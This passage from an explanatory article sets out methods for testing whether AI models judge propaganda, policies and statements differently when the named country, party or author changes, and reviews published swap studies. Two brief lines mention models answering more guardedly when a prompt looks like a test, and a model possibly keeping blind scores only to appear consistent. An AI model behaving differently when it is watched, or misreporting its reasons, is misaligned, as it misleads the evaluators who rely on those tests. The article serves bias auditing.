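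*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier results. Lowering it can turn small differences in probability into all-or-nothing answers, or hide them. It is better to run the test at the temperature analysts will use and average over repeated runs.

If the software allows it, the tester can also give both versions the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Young and Matthews compared patients this way. They noted that runs for the noise floor must use different seeds, so they also compared patients across different seeds to make the two figures comparable.

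A test also needs controls to show that it can detect real effects and doesn't find imaginary ones. When Yang and colleagues changed a patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, 87% of one model's answers changed, as did 96% of another's. They also made patients a year older, which should have had almost no effect on answers to the same question, and for most of their measures it had almost none. For influence campaigns, a tester could ask whether the sponsor's government holds competitive national elections, then change the country. For a harmless change, the tester could move the campaign from a Tuesday to a Wednesday. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another useful check, comparing two samples from the same model under the same conditions.

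### A worked example with 200 cases

Suppose a tester writes 200 campaigns aimed at audiences in third countries. A model scores each one for deception from 1 to 5, five times with a Chinese label and five times with an American label. The tester uses the median of each set of five scores to keep the arithmetic simple. All the numbers here are invented.

| Chinese-label score minus American-label score | Cases |
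|---|---|
| −2 | 5 |
| −1 | 30 |
| 0 | 95 |
| +1 | 60 |
| +2 | 10 |

The differences add up to −10 − 30 + 60 + 20 = 40, so the label effect is 40/200 = 0.20 points. The standard error shows how much this average would typically vary if the tester drew a different set of 200 cases:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n = 0.84 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.06

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 0.08 to 0.32. The model therefore seems to score campaigns slightly higher when they are attributed to China.

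Comparing the two versions of each case makes the test much more precise, because it removes the variation that arises when some campaigns are more deceptive than others under either label. Suppose the scores under each label have a standard deviation of 1.2. If the tester treated them as two unrelated sets of 200 cases, the standard error of the difference would be 0.12. The interval would run from −0.04 to 0.44, which includes zero, so the tester could miss the effect.

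The cases also need to be independent. If the tester had written only 40 campaigns and reworded each one five times, the true uncertainty would probably be larger than this formula gives. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one widely used reading test. Writing more campaigns reduces the uncertainty more than rewording the same ones.

A reader who acts on verdicts will care more about how often they change. Suppose a score of 4 or 5 means the model calls a campaign "seriously deceptive". The model gives that verdict only under the Chinese label in 24 cases (12%) and only under the American label in 10 (5%). The other 166 verdicts are the same under both labels. So 17% of verdicts change, and the share of "seriously deceptive" verdicts is 7 percentage points higher under the Chinese label.

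Some of those flips are noise. The tester runs each American-labelled case five more times and compares the new median with the old one to see how many. Suppose 16 verdicts (8%) change on the rerun, and 24 (12%) change when the tester tries harmless rewordings. Swapping the label changes 17%, but with only 200 cases, the extra five points over rewording could easily be due to chance.

The direction of the flips is better evidence, because noise and random rewording probably wouldn't favour either country. If each of the 34 flips had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would happen only about 2.4% of the time. So the evidence supports a modest tilt against China, but reporting that "17% of verdicts depend on the country" would overstate it.

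Testing many parties and models will also produce some apparent effects by chance. Out of 100 comparisons with no true effect, about five will fall outside their 95% intervals. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

### Why an average of zero isn't enough

A second model might flip 30 verdicts against China and 30 against the United States. The net change is zero, but the label has changed 30% of the verdicts. Perhaps the model is harsher on China when a campaign concerns technology and harsher on the United States when it concerns war. Someone who uses the model only for technology would then get verdicts consistently tilted against China, which the average does not show, so a tester should also report results by subject.

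The same cancellation occurs elsewhere in AI testing. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong between the first version and the second, and 8.5% went from wrong to right.

One remedy is to report the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, as Garg and colleagues did. In the table above, that is (10 + 30 + 60 + 20)/200 = 0.60 points, three times the label effect. Noise raises this figure too, so the tester should compare it with the average size of the changes between repeated runs under the same label.

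Failing to find a label effect doesn't show that a model is consistent, because a small or noisy test will miss most effects. Young and Matthews report the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For the 200 cases above, that is 0.17 points, so the test would often miss a label effect of 0.1. In their first study, they found no significant difference in opioid recommendations between patients of different races and sexes, but could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

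To claim consistency, the tester needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest label effect that would be too small to matter. The model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its label effect lies within that margin of zero. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Suppose the margin is 0.10 and a third model has a label effect of 0.03, with the same standard error of 0.06. Its interval runs from −0.07 to 0.13. The effect isn't statistically significant, but the model doesn't pass because the interval extends beyond 0.10.

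Singh gives a formula for planning a test that is large enough:

cases needed = (2.49 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ margin)²

With a standard deviation of 0.84 and a margin of 0.10, that comes to about 440 cases. Using 2.49 gives a model with no label effect about a 60% chance of passing, rather than the 80% Singh intended, because the interval has to stay within the margin on both sides. Replacing 2.49 with 2.93 raises the chance to 80% and the requirement to about 600 cases. With either figure, halving the margin would quadruple the number of cases needed.

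The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wanted the third model to pass could set the margin at 0.15 afterward. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins calculated from the data "exclusion bounds", because they show which effects the test can rule out but not whether the remaining ones matter. Singh examined 16 public claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

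A sensible margin depends on how people use the scores. A label effect of 0.10 might not matter in a rough sorting tool, but it could matter if a platform removes every campaign that scores above a cut-off. The tester should set a separate limit on flipped verdicts, since the average label effect can stay within 0.10 while verdicts flip in both directions.

### Crossing real material with both labels

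Invented cases are easy to control but may be simpler than the material analysts see. A crossed design uses real material from both sides and shows each side's material under both labels. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, varied the attribution of peace plans in this way with people. Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side.

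For influence campaigns, a tester could use posts from the French and Russian networks that Facebook removed in the Central African Republic in 2020. Both networks used fake accounts to address the same foreign public. Suppose a model gives their posts these average scores for deception:

| Material | Russian label | French label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian network's posts | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
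| French network's posts | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Effect of the content | 0.8 | 0.8 | |

With the true labels, the Russian posts score 3.9 and the French ones 2.6, a gap of 1.3 points. The crossed design shows that 0.8 of this gap comes from the content and 0.5 from the name. The content effect isn't necessarily bias, because the Russian posts may have been more deceptive. Someone would have to check the posts against the rubric to find out.

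A label's effect can also depend on whether it fits the content. If both sets of mislabeled posts scored 0.4 higher, perhaps because they looked odd, the label effect would be 0.1 for the Russian posts and 0.9 for the French ones. The average would still be 0.5, so the tester should report each row separately.

A test of historical judgements suggests that models react to such mismatches. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models two countries' accounts of the same event and asked which was correct. For events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini rejected both accounts 7.1% of the time when the country names were right and 42.9% when they were swapped. A newer model that knows more history may be even better at spotting a wrong label.

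### How a swap can mislead

Some swaps make no sense. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency medicine, left 22 cases, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints, out of its gender swaps. It would also make no sense to label a post about "our president, Vladimir Putin" as the work of the American government.

Other swaps make sense but shouldn't produce equal scores. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is a common insult, whereas "That's so straight" isn't. A message telling a Chinese exile that the police will visit their parents in Shanghai is a far more credible threat from Beijing than from Washington. A tester should leave such cases out of the average and report how many were excluded, because they may include some of the most serious campaigns.

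Famous events are hard to use in a swap test because the model's training data may identify who was responsible. If a tester describes the 2014 chemical hoax in Louisiana and blames Ukraine, a model may link the hoax to the Internet Research Agency and ignore the label or treat the whole description as unreliable. The tester can ask the model afterwards whether it recognises the event, and analyse the recognised events separately.

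Content can reveal the party even when the event is unfamiliar. Posts that call Zelenskyy a drug addict and praise the Russian army suggest a Russian source however they are labelled. The model may then treat both versions as Russian, and the test will underestimate its bias. Removing names doesn't fully solve this. Young and Matthews cite research in which people's identities could still be inferred from anonymised résumés.

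A label can also change what the model assumes about facts the case leaves out. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that survey respondents who read that a country was "a democracy" were more likely to assume it was in Europe, so their answers didn't isolate their views about democracy. A model told that a campaign is Chinese might assume that it has a large budget and close state control. A higher severity score might then come from those assumptions rather than from hostility to China.

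The tester can look for such assumptions by asking the model to estimate the budget under each label. Stating the budget in the case helps, but Dafoe and colleagues found that adding details mainly corrected beliefs about those details and closely related ones. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't work, but describing a situation in which chance determined the feature of interest was more effective. For example, a test case could have a marketing firm receive identical offers from Chinese and American agencies and toss a coin to choose its client. The coin toss gives the model less reason to assume that the campaigns differ in other ways, although the odd story may also affect the answers.

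The effect of a prompt's language can be mistaken for the effect of the country label. If a tester asks about a Chinese campaign in Chinese and an American one in English, any gap in scores could come from the country or the language. Salnikov and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave different factual answers in different languages. The tester should use both labels in both languages and compare scores only within a language.

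Asking a model to justify its score can change the score. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, had models rate identical policies that were said to have the support of different governments. When DeepSeek gave only a number out of 100, it rated policies 4.2 points higher with American support than with Russian support. When it also had to give a short justification, the gap was 27.0 points. A test that asks only for numbers may therefore be a poor guide to how a tool that writes explanations will behave, and Chupilkin recommends testing both with and without justifications.

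A model may answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a test. Young and Matthews suggest that stating a patient's race openly could prompt a guarded answer, so they also tried names alone. They detected no bias with either method. A bare question about "a Chinese government campaign" may also look like a fairness test, especially if the model's developer has used paired prompts of its own. Placing the country in an ordinary detail, such as the contractor's address in a long case file, makes the test less obvious.

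### What a swap cannot detect

A model can pass every swap with criteria that happen to favour one side. Suppose it counts fake accounts as deceptive but ignores advertisements that hide their sponsor. Changing the country won't change its scores, because it applies the same rule to everyone. The rule will still favour a government that has moved from fake accounts to such advertisements, as the Pentagon's contractors seem to have done. Someone has to examine the rubric to find this kind of problem.

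A swap test also uses a case that somebody has already found and written down, so it can't measure how readily a model investigates each side. A model with search tools may look for the owners of a Russian website but accept an American site's description of itself. Kusner and colleagues describe a similar problem in policing, where neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, and a resident with no arrest record may just not have been caught. To measure readiness to investigate, a tester could give the model identical leads under different labels and count how many searches it makes for each.

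Consistency also doesn't make a verdict correct. A model that gives every campaign a 3 has a label effect of zero, and so does one that always calls forged recordings genuine. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can give identical answers to both versions of every case while being right only about the cases that typically involve one group. For instance, a model might recognise the cloned newspaper sites typical of Russian campaigns but miss the paid influencers in the American campaign about AI, whatever label each carries. To detect this, testers need a separate set of cases with well-established answers, including methods that each side commonly uses.

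## What swap tests have found

Most swap tests on countries and party leaders have covered opinions, policies, legal disputes or historical events, not propaganda. In most of them, changing the name changed the model's rating. China and Russia often got worse ratings than the United States, but the gap depended on the model, the subject and the form of the request. Part of the gap arose because the new name didn't fit the text, rather than from bias against a country.

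### Opinions credited to a person from China

In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether models agree less with a statement when the prompt says who wrote it. The four models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, from pandemic lockdowns to Taiwan's sovereignty, for 4,800 in all. All four then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others credited the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

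The preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, has the same design. When no source was given, the models' average agreement with one another's statements was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. The main exception was the topic of Taiwan, on which DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok 2's statements was only 56%.

Crediting a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek, the only Chinese one, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 percentage points below the unattributed rating. The drops were larger for three topics in international politics, namely Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza:

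| Model | Fall in agreement with a Chinese author, international politics |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 points |
| Mistral | 4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | 2.6 points |

Crediting statements to "a language model" changed each model's average by less than one point, so these drops weren't a general reaction to seeing an author.

In one example, Grok 2 wrote a statement calling for the recognition of Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The same change of author lowered the score of a pro-Ukrainian statement from 95% to 15% and that of a defence of press freedom from 95% to 20%. DeepSeek's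 average fall of 24 points could mean that it scored every statement somewhat lower or that it rejected about a quarter of them outright. The examples look more like outright rejection, although Germani and Spitale picked them as illustrations.

An American label could have the same effect. Grok 2 gave 95% to a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare when "a person" wrote it and 0% when "a person from the USA" did, on the grounds that the statement didn't match the American system. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) therefore reinterprets the results as showing that models respond to whether a position fits its source. Germani and Spitale similarly suggest that models expect people to share their government's views. Both explanations rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal what produced the scores.

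The experiment can't fully separate hostility to Chinese authors from this kind of mismatch. The models wrote the statements themselves, and the published examples take positions that Beijing rejects or avoids. To separate the two, a tester would also need statements of Beijing's own views, credited in turn to Chinese and American authors. The Gaza results hint at what that test might find. DeepSeek agreed 1.2 points more when a statement was credited to a Chinese author and 1.5 points less when it was credited to an American, and Mistral showed a similar pattern.

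If mismatch is the main cause, it could have a perverse effect on assessments of influence campaigns. The model would rate a Chinese exile who writes in favour of Taiwan's independence as less credible, but would not mark down a contractor who repeats Beijing's line under a Chinese name.

### Policies with foreign backers

Mismatch is less of a problem in Chupilkin's experiment because any of the four governments named could plausibly have backed the policies. One policy was a shared digital platform for customs paperwork, and the other was a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents. Each model scored its approval from 0 to 100, either with a number alone or with a short justification as well:

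| Model and type of answer | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, with reasons | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet, number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet, with reasons | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasons | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
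| DeepSeek Chat, number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat, with reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Asking the models for reasons had no consistent effect. It created a gap in DeepSeek's answers, which had shown no statistically significant differences when the model gave only numbers. It narrowed Gemini's gap between the United States and China from 35.1 points to 15.8, and between the United States and Russia from 48.8 to 32.8. GPT-5 barely changed, and Claude became harsher only on Russia.

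In their written reasons, the models attributed different risks to the same policy depending on who supported it. DeepSeek wrote that European support "adds credibility" but that Russian support "may signal ulterior motives". Such suspicion is easier to defend for the cyber platform, because a hostile government could exploit reports of other countries' security weaknesses. Claude's penalties were concentrated on that platform, which it scored about 27 points lower with Chinese backing and 29 points lower with Russian backing than with American backing. The corresponding gaps for the customs platform were 8 points and 1 point. Gemini scored the customs platform 48.5 points lower when Russia supported it, which is much harder to justify by the risks of sharing customs forms.

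Chupilkin tested only two policies and ran each combination of policy and backer only ten times, so every figure in the table averages 20 answers. The small number of policies is the more serious limit. The large gaps in GPT-5, Claude and Gemini are convincing evidence that a backer's name can matter, but the exact figures may not hold for policies on trade, health or war.

### Historical disputes with the names exchanged

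Salnikov and colleagues covered far more cases, with a dataset of 109 events from 55 conflicts involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, a model read a neutral description and two national accounts. It could choose either account, call both "incorrect or misleading", or call both equally correct. In the baseline version, the prompt left out which country each account came from. A second version labeled the accounts with the correct countries, and a third swapped the labels.

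Fourteen events involved the United States and China. With three runs each, every model gave 42 answers per version:

| Model | Chose the American account, baseline | "Both incorrect", baseline | "Both incorrect", correct names | "Both incorrect", swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 34 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 12 | 2 | 11 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 13 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
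| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

GPT-4o-mini and the Russian model GigaChat usually preferred the American account, while Llama and Qwen most often called the two equally correct. A preference for one country's accounts doesn't by itself show bias, because those accounts may be more accurate. The baseline wasn't truly blind either, since the wording of each account reveals its side in the example Salnikov and colleagues print.

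That example concerns the Greek Civil War, and it also helps explain why so many answers became "both incorrect" after the swap. The American account defends US aid to the Greek government as support for democracy, while the Soviet account condemns outside interference in Greek affairs. Swapping the names presents the defence of American aid as the Soviet view. No Soviet government held that view, so a model that has learned the history has good reason to reject both accounts. The answer options don't distinguish a false account of the event from an accurate one attributed to the wrong country. The rise in "both incorrect" is therefore probably due, at least in part, to models detecting the wrong attribution, and is weak evidence of which country they favour.

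Naming the countries changed the models' answers even when the names were correct. GigaChat chose the American account 30 times in the baseline but only 6 times when the prompt named the countries, and its "equally correct" answers rose from 6 to 26. The names apparently made its answers more diplomatic. GPT-4o-mini changed much less, from 34 American choices to 30.

Salnikov and colleagues also added a sentence to the baseline prompt asking the model to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. This changed the number of American choices by only one or two out of 42 in each model, and sometimes increased it. By contrast, an instruction to answer as "a Chinese patriot" led all four models to choose the Chinese account at least 39 times out of 42. So the models could follow an instruction about perspective when it made clear which answer to give, but a request to be unbiased doesn't specify what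 an unbiased answer to the dispute would be.

### Wars that haven't happened

Swap tests can use invented events to avoid contradicting known history. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swaps the aggressor and the victim. Every scenario takes place in the future, in places with names such as "Eastville". The 32 country pairs included enemies such as Russia and Ukraine, rivals such as China and the United States, uncontested pairs such as France and Germany, and fictional pairs such as Estrygon and Barataria. Seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, gave each act a legal classification, rated its severity and argued for each side.

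Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each of 5,600 pairs. It scored their unevenness from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions, for a maximum of 15: loaded wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and assignment of responsibility. For countries in conflict or tension, the models' average scores ranged from 2.87 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 4.96 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B.

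Much of that unevenness was unrelated to politics. Every model also gave somewhat different answers for fictional and uncontested countries, but unevenness scores were higher for countries in conflict or tension, by 0.50 points (Google's Gemma 4) to 2.11 points (Qwen3.5-122B). Abboud and colleagues also reworded the opening sentence of the prompts without changing the countries. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to the unevenness from rewording. The judging model's own bias had little effect on the result, since hiding the countries' names from it changed the scores only slightly.

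This is stronger evidence of a label effect than the historical test offers, because nothing in the scenarios contradicts either version. But the score measures only how much two answers differ, so it can't show whether a model favored China or the other country. In some models, much of the difference arose because the model refused to answer, or disputed the scenario's premise, for only one of the two countries. An analyst would notice a refusal more easily than a small change in tone.

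### Whether models favour their makers' countries

In two swap tests, models did not consistently favour the country of the company that built them. In Germani and Spitale's study, DeepSeek, a Chinese model, reacted most strongly against Chinese authors. *PowerBench* (2026) gave 24 models requests that would shift power from one country to another, then swapped the countries. The models' geopolitical bias had the same direction whether an American or a Chinese company had built them. Swapping two neutral countries made no detectable difference.

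*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) seems to contradict this. Bladon and Bent compared seven base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that had also gone through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. The models chose between countries in paired scenarios covering 28 country pairs. After post-training, the choices of six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country or region.

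The two findings may be compatible because Bladon and Bent measured a change and *PowerBench* measured finished models. Suppose a Chinese base model scores China 10 points below the United States, and post-training reduces the gap to 4. The model has moved towards China but still favours the United States. The tasks also differ, since choosing between two countries isn't the same as refusing to help one of them.

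Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training and not from the original training text, which includes many news reports. However, Waight and colleagues shifted a model's answers by training it further on Chinese state media, so training text can still be a source of bias.

The studies also found different effects of prompt language. Bladon and Bent found that the Mistral model favoured France only when the prompt was in French. Salnikov and colleagues translated their prompts into Chinese, Russian and French and found only marginal changes overall. Even so, in one comparison GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the Chinese one for 11 of 14 events in English and 8 of 14 in Chinese, though with so few events the difference could be chance.

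The task given to the model matters at least as much. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only the names of countries, companies and other entities. Models associated rich Western countries with high credibility, but when asked about breaches of international law, they penalised powerful states whether Western or not. *PowerBench* detected no net bias for or against China, but models were more reluctant to help China take power from its allies and from neutral countries, a difference that a single score for "bias against China" would hide.

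### Spanish party leaders

Domestic parties can produce label effects too. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,075 X posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, collected before the general election on 29 November 2026. Pedro Sánchez leads the centre-left PSOE, Alberto Núñez Feijóo the centre-right PP and Santiago Abascal the radical-right VOX. The researchers removed names and party references, then presented each post four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name.

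The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, role-played 791 invented people with different moral and cultural values rather than giving its own opinion. It scored each one's reaction to the post as support (+1), neutral (0) or rejection (−1). Naming Sánchez or Feijóo lowered the average score by 0.10, and naming Abascal lowered it by 0.19. A fall of 0.10 is equivalent to one judgement in ten moving down one step, for example from support to neutral.

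These averages hid opposite reactions. Left-leaning personas penalised Sánchez least and Abascal most, while right-leaning ones penalised Feijóo least and Sánchez most. The prompts for judging posts did not include a persona's political position, so the model must have inferred likely loyalties from values such as respect for authority. On corruption, every leader's name reduced support in every group.

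Real voters respond to leaders' names, so a model that imitates them should too. The order in which the left, centre and right personas preferred the leaders matched the average order in 48 Spanish public surveys from 2022 to 2026. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has a double standard, but it suggests that a label effect could vary with the role or user profile in the prompt. The effect could also be out of date. The personas' preferences matched surveys from before the model's June 2024 knowledge cutoff better than recent ones, and from 2025 the match weakened among right-wing respondents.

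Mismatch remains a problem even with real posts. A simple keyword check found that 46% were implausible under at least one leader's name, for instance because they spoke on behalf of the government. Yeste and colleagues say the check missed many more.

They also cite research in which models judged politicians without playing a role. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that adding a party's name to a statement changed the sentiment models attributed to it. The large audit that compared countries and companies also covered politicians. According to Yeste and colleagues, it contained 1.9 billion data points and found that models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones. A tool that describes one party's posts as angrier will probably influence how an analyst reads them, even though sentiment isn't propaganda.

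### How people react to the same labels

In *Judgments of Propaganda Near and Far*, a master's thesis at York University in Canada, Dunk (2022) showed Canadians identical propaganda videos attributed to either the Canadian government or a foreign one. A covert measure found no difference in how they judged the videos. When asked explicitly about propaganda, they rated the videos attributed to their own government as more like propaganda than those attributed to a foreign one. How strongly they identified with Canada made no difference.

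Other experiments found that people favored their own side, as one might expect. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* cites a 2018 study by Hanel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with uncontroversial aphorisms when they were credited to politicians from their own party. The Israeli participants in the peace-plan experiments also thought less of a plan when it seemed to come from the other side.

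The American and Israeli studies asked participants whether they agreed with something, whereas Dunk asked whether it was propaganda. A Canadian could approve of a government video and still recognise that it was trying to persuade. Perhaps the participants were also more alert to their own government's methods, or wanted to appear fair. Whatever the reason, knowing which way a label shifts agreement may not help predict which way it shifts judgements of propaganda. The same could be true of models, and most experiments on them measure something closer to agreement.

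In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the logic of comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Each comment had a label attributing it to a human, an AI or a combination of the two. People gave fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when the label was "human" and 2.53 when it was "AI". The models' ratings stayed largely stable across the labels.

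*The human-authorship halo* (2025) found the opposite in literary criticism. Reversing the labels on human and AI passages moved the preferences of 14 models by 25.8 percentage points. The models also changed their explanations, sometimes praising a feature under one label and faulting it under the other. This may be because reputation has more room to affect a judgment of literary quality than a judgment of whether an argument contains a fallacy. If so, a model should be more consistent when asked whether an account uses a false identity than when asked how sinister a campaign is. But this is only a hypothesis about influence campaigns, since neither experiment used countries or parties, and Nahar and colleagues deliberately chose neutral subjects.

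### Leanings measured without a swap

No tester can exchange Russia and Ukraine in an account of the 2022 invasion without changing what happened. Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026), in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, instead gave models neutral English statements about events in the war and compared their answers with texts from Russian-oriented and Ukrainian-oriented news outlets and Telegram channels. In simplified form, the measure is:

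leaning towards Russia = distance from the Ukrainian text − distance from the Russian text

"Distance" here is a software estimate of difference in meaning. Each model had a stable leaning across several kinds of prompt, which standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect. Shabat and colleagues also examined how the leaning appeared in features such as framing, emotional language and the choice of place names.

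This method can reveal one-sided vocabulary in a model's ordinary writing, which a numerical rating would miss. It can't show by itself that the vocabulary is unfair. An accurate report of Russia's invasion will be closer to a Ukrainian article about it than to a Russian one that calls it a "special military operation". Someone still has to check whether each difference reflects the facts or loyalty to one side.

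Ratings of news outlets raise a similar difficulty. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) asked three open-weight models to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets from their names alone. It compared the models' ratings with those from experts at the website Media Bias/Fact Check and from people of different political views, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

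The models' credibility ratings of American outlets had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.84 with experts' ratings, 0.36 to 0.44 with Democrats' and −0.24 to −0.01 with Republicans'. The models' ratings therefore look closer to Democrats', but so do the experts', which had a correlation of 0.72 with Democrats'. The models may have learned the experts' judgements and, with them, the political pattern. GPT-OSS-120B named a ratings organisation in 1.8% of its explanations, which suggests that its training data included such ratings. High agreement with experts could therefore partly come from recalling those ratings.

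Because the models saw only names, this study can't separate an outlet's reputation from the quality of a particular article. In a 2025 experiment cited by Yeste and colleagues, Park and Kim separated the two by changing the outlet's name while keeping the article the same. The models' ratings of the article's political bias moved towards the named outlet's known leaning. This is much clearer evidence that models give too much weight to the outlet's name when they can read the full article.

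### From opinions to influence campaigns

None of these experiments with models takes posts from a real covert operation, changes which government is named as the sponsor, and asks whether the posts are propaganda. Suitable material exists, such as the Storm-1516 articles that Icard and colleagues analysed. *SWARM* (2026) presents a set of search results in several languages that people labelled by whether they support Russian propaganda narratives. It found that the source was not a usable proxy for the content, because ordinary outlets that no blocklist would contain also spread the narratives. A model that relied on source names would miss those articles.

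*SWARM*'s annotations would let a tester measure a model's errors as well as differences in its answers. Suppose human readers have decided that 100 articles support a propaganda narrative and 100 don't. If a model correctly identifies 90 of the first group under a Russian label but only 70 under a French one, it misses 20 more because of the label. If it also wrongly flags 15 of the second group under the Russian label and 5 under the French one, the Russian label increases both correct identifications and false positives. The published swap tests can't show that trade-off because they measure opinions and policy preferences, which have no agreed correct answer.

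The existing results are more relevant to some of an analyst's judgements than to others. Chupilkin's experiment on policy approval is the most relevant to judging how serious a campaign is, because both tasks invite a model to consider a government's intentions. The legal scenarios are relevant to vocabulary and excuses, since they show whether a model describes the same act in the same way for both sides. Neither kind of test shows much about whether a model will recognise fake accounts or forged recordings consistently. Those questions have more definite criteria, so a country's name may influence the answers less, but the word "propaganda" could itself strengthen the association with Russia or China.

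Another limit is that companies have since replaced all the models that Germani and Spitale, Chupilkin, and Salnikov and colleagues tested. Abboud and colleagues found label effects in newer open-weight models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, so the problem didn't disappear with the older ones. But nobody ran the same test on both generations, so these studies can't show whether the problem has shrunk. In the legal scenarios, OpenAI's larger open-weight model was more even than its smaller one, scoring 2.87 against 4.53.

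An analyst therefore can't correct a current model's verdicts by adding back the penalties from these papers. Even within Chupilkin's experiment, Claude lowered its rating of a Chinese-backed policy by 8 points for customs and 27 for cyber incidents. Adding back the 17.5-point average would have overcorrected the customs rating and undercorrected the cyber one, though some of the cyber penalty may have been a reasonable response to risk.

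## Ways to make a model's judgements more consistent

Asking a model to be unbiased barely changed its answers in Salnikov and colleagues' test on historical disputes. More promising remedies change the information the model has when it scores a campaign, or what it has to write down.

### Scoring blind, then revealing the name

A model can score a campaign against a written rubric before the analyst names the suspected party. The analyst first removes all party labels from the case file. The model scores each feature and cites its evidence, and the software saves the scores. Once the analyst names the party, the model may change any score, but it has to record the change and the criterion that justifies it.

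Suppose 40 Facebook accounts pose as teachers in Ghana and praise a company's bid to connect schools to the internet. Their posts get a few hundred shares. The analyst also has a contract showing that the Chinese government hired the operators, but withholds it at first because its details would identify the client. The model scores each feature from 0 to 2:

| Feature | Blind score | Score after the reveal | Model's reason for the change | Reviewer's decision |
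|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | 2 | 2 | No change | |
| Hidden sponsor | 2 | 2 | No change | |
| Reach | 1 | 2 | China has vast propaganda resources | Reject: resources don't alter the number of shares |
| False claims | Unknown | 1 | Chinese campaigns often mislead | Reject: nobody has checked these claims |
| Future risk | Unknown | 1 | The contract schedules two more campaigns | Accept: the same schedule would count against any client |

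The total rises from 5 to 8 after the reveal, then falls to 6 when the reviewer rejects two changes. Someone who saw only the total of 8 wouldn't know that two points came from China's reputation. The analyst can also repeat the reveal with an American client in the contract. If the model then leaves the score for reach at 1, it is applying its rule about resources only to China.

Germani and Spitale's experiment supports the blind stage, since the four models mostly agreed about statements with no named author and agreed less once the prompt named one. The University of Zurich's summary, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, therefore advises users to ask each question twice, with and without the source. The experiment didn't test whether a model gives its real reasons when it changes a score. A model might also keep its blind scores to look consistent, which would hide the effect of the author's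 name on its other answers.

The procedure at least doubles the number of model calls, and somebody has to review the changes. That is practical for a report that accuses a government, but probably not for sorting a million posts.

### Where blinding fails

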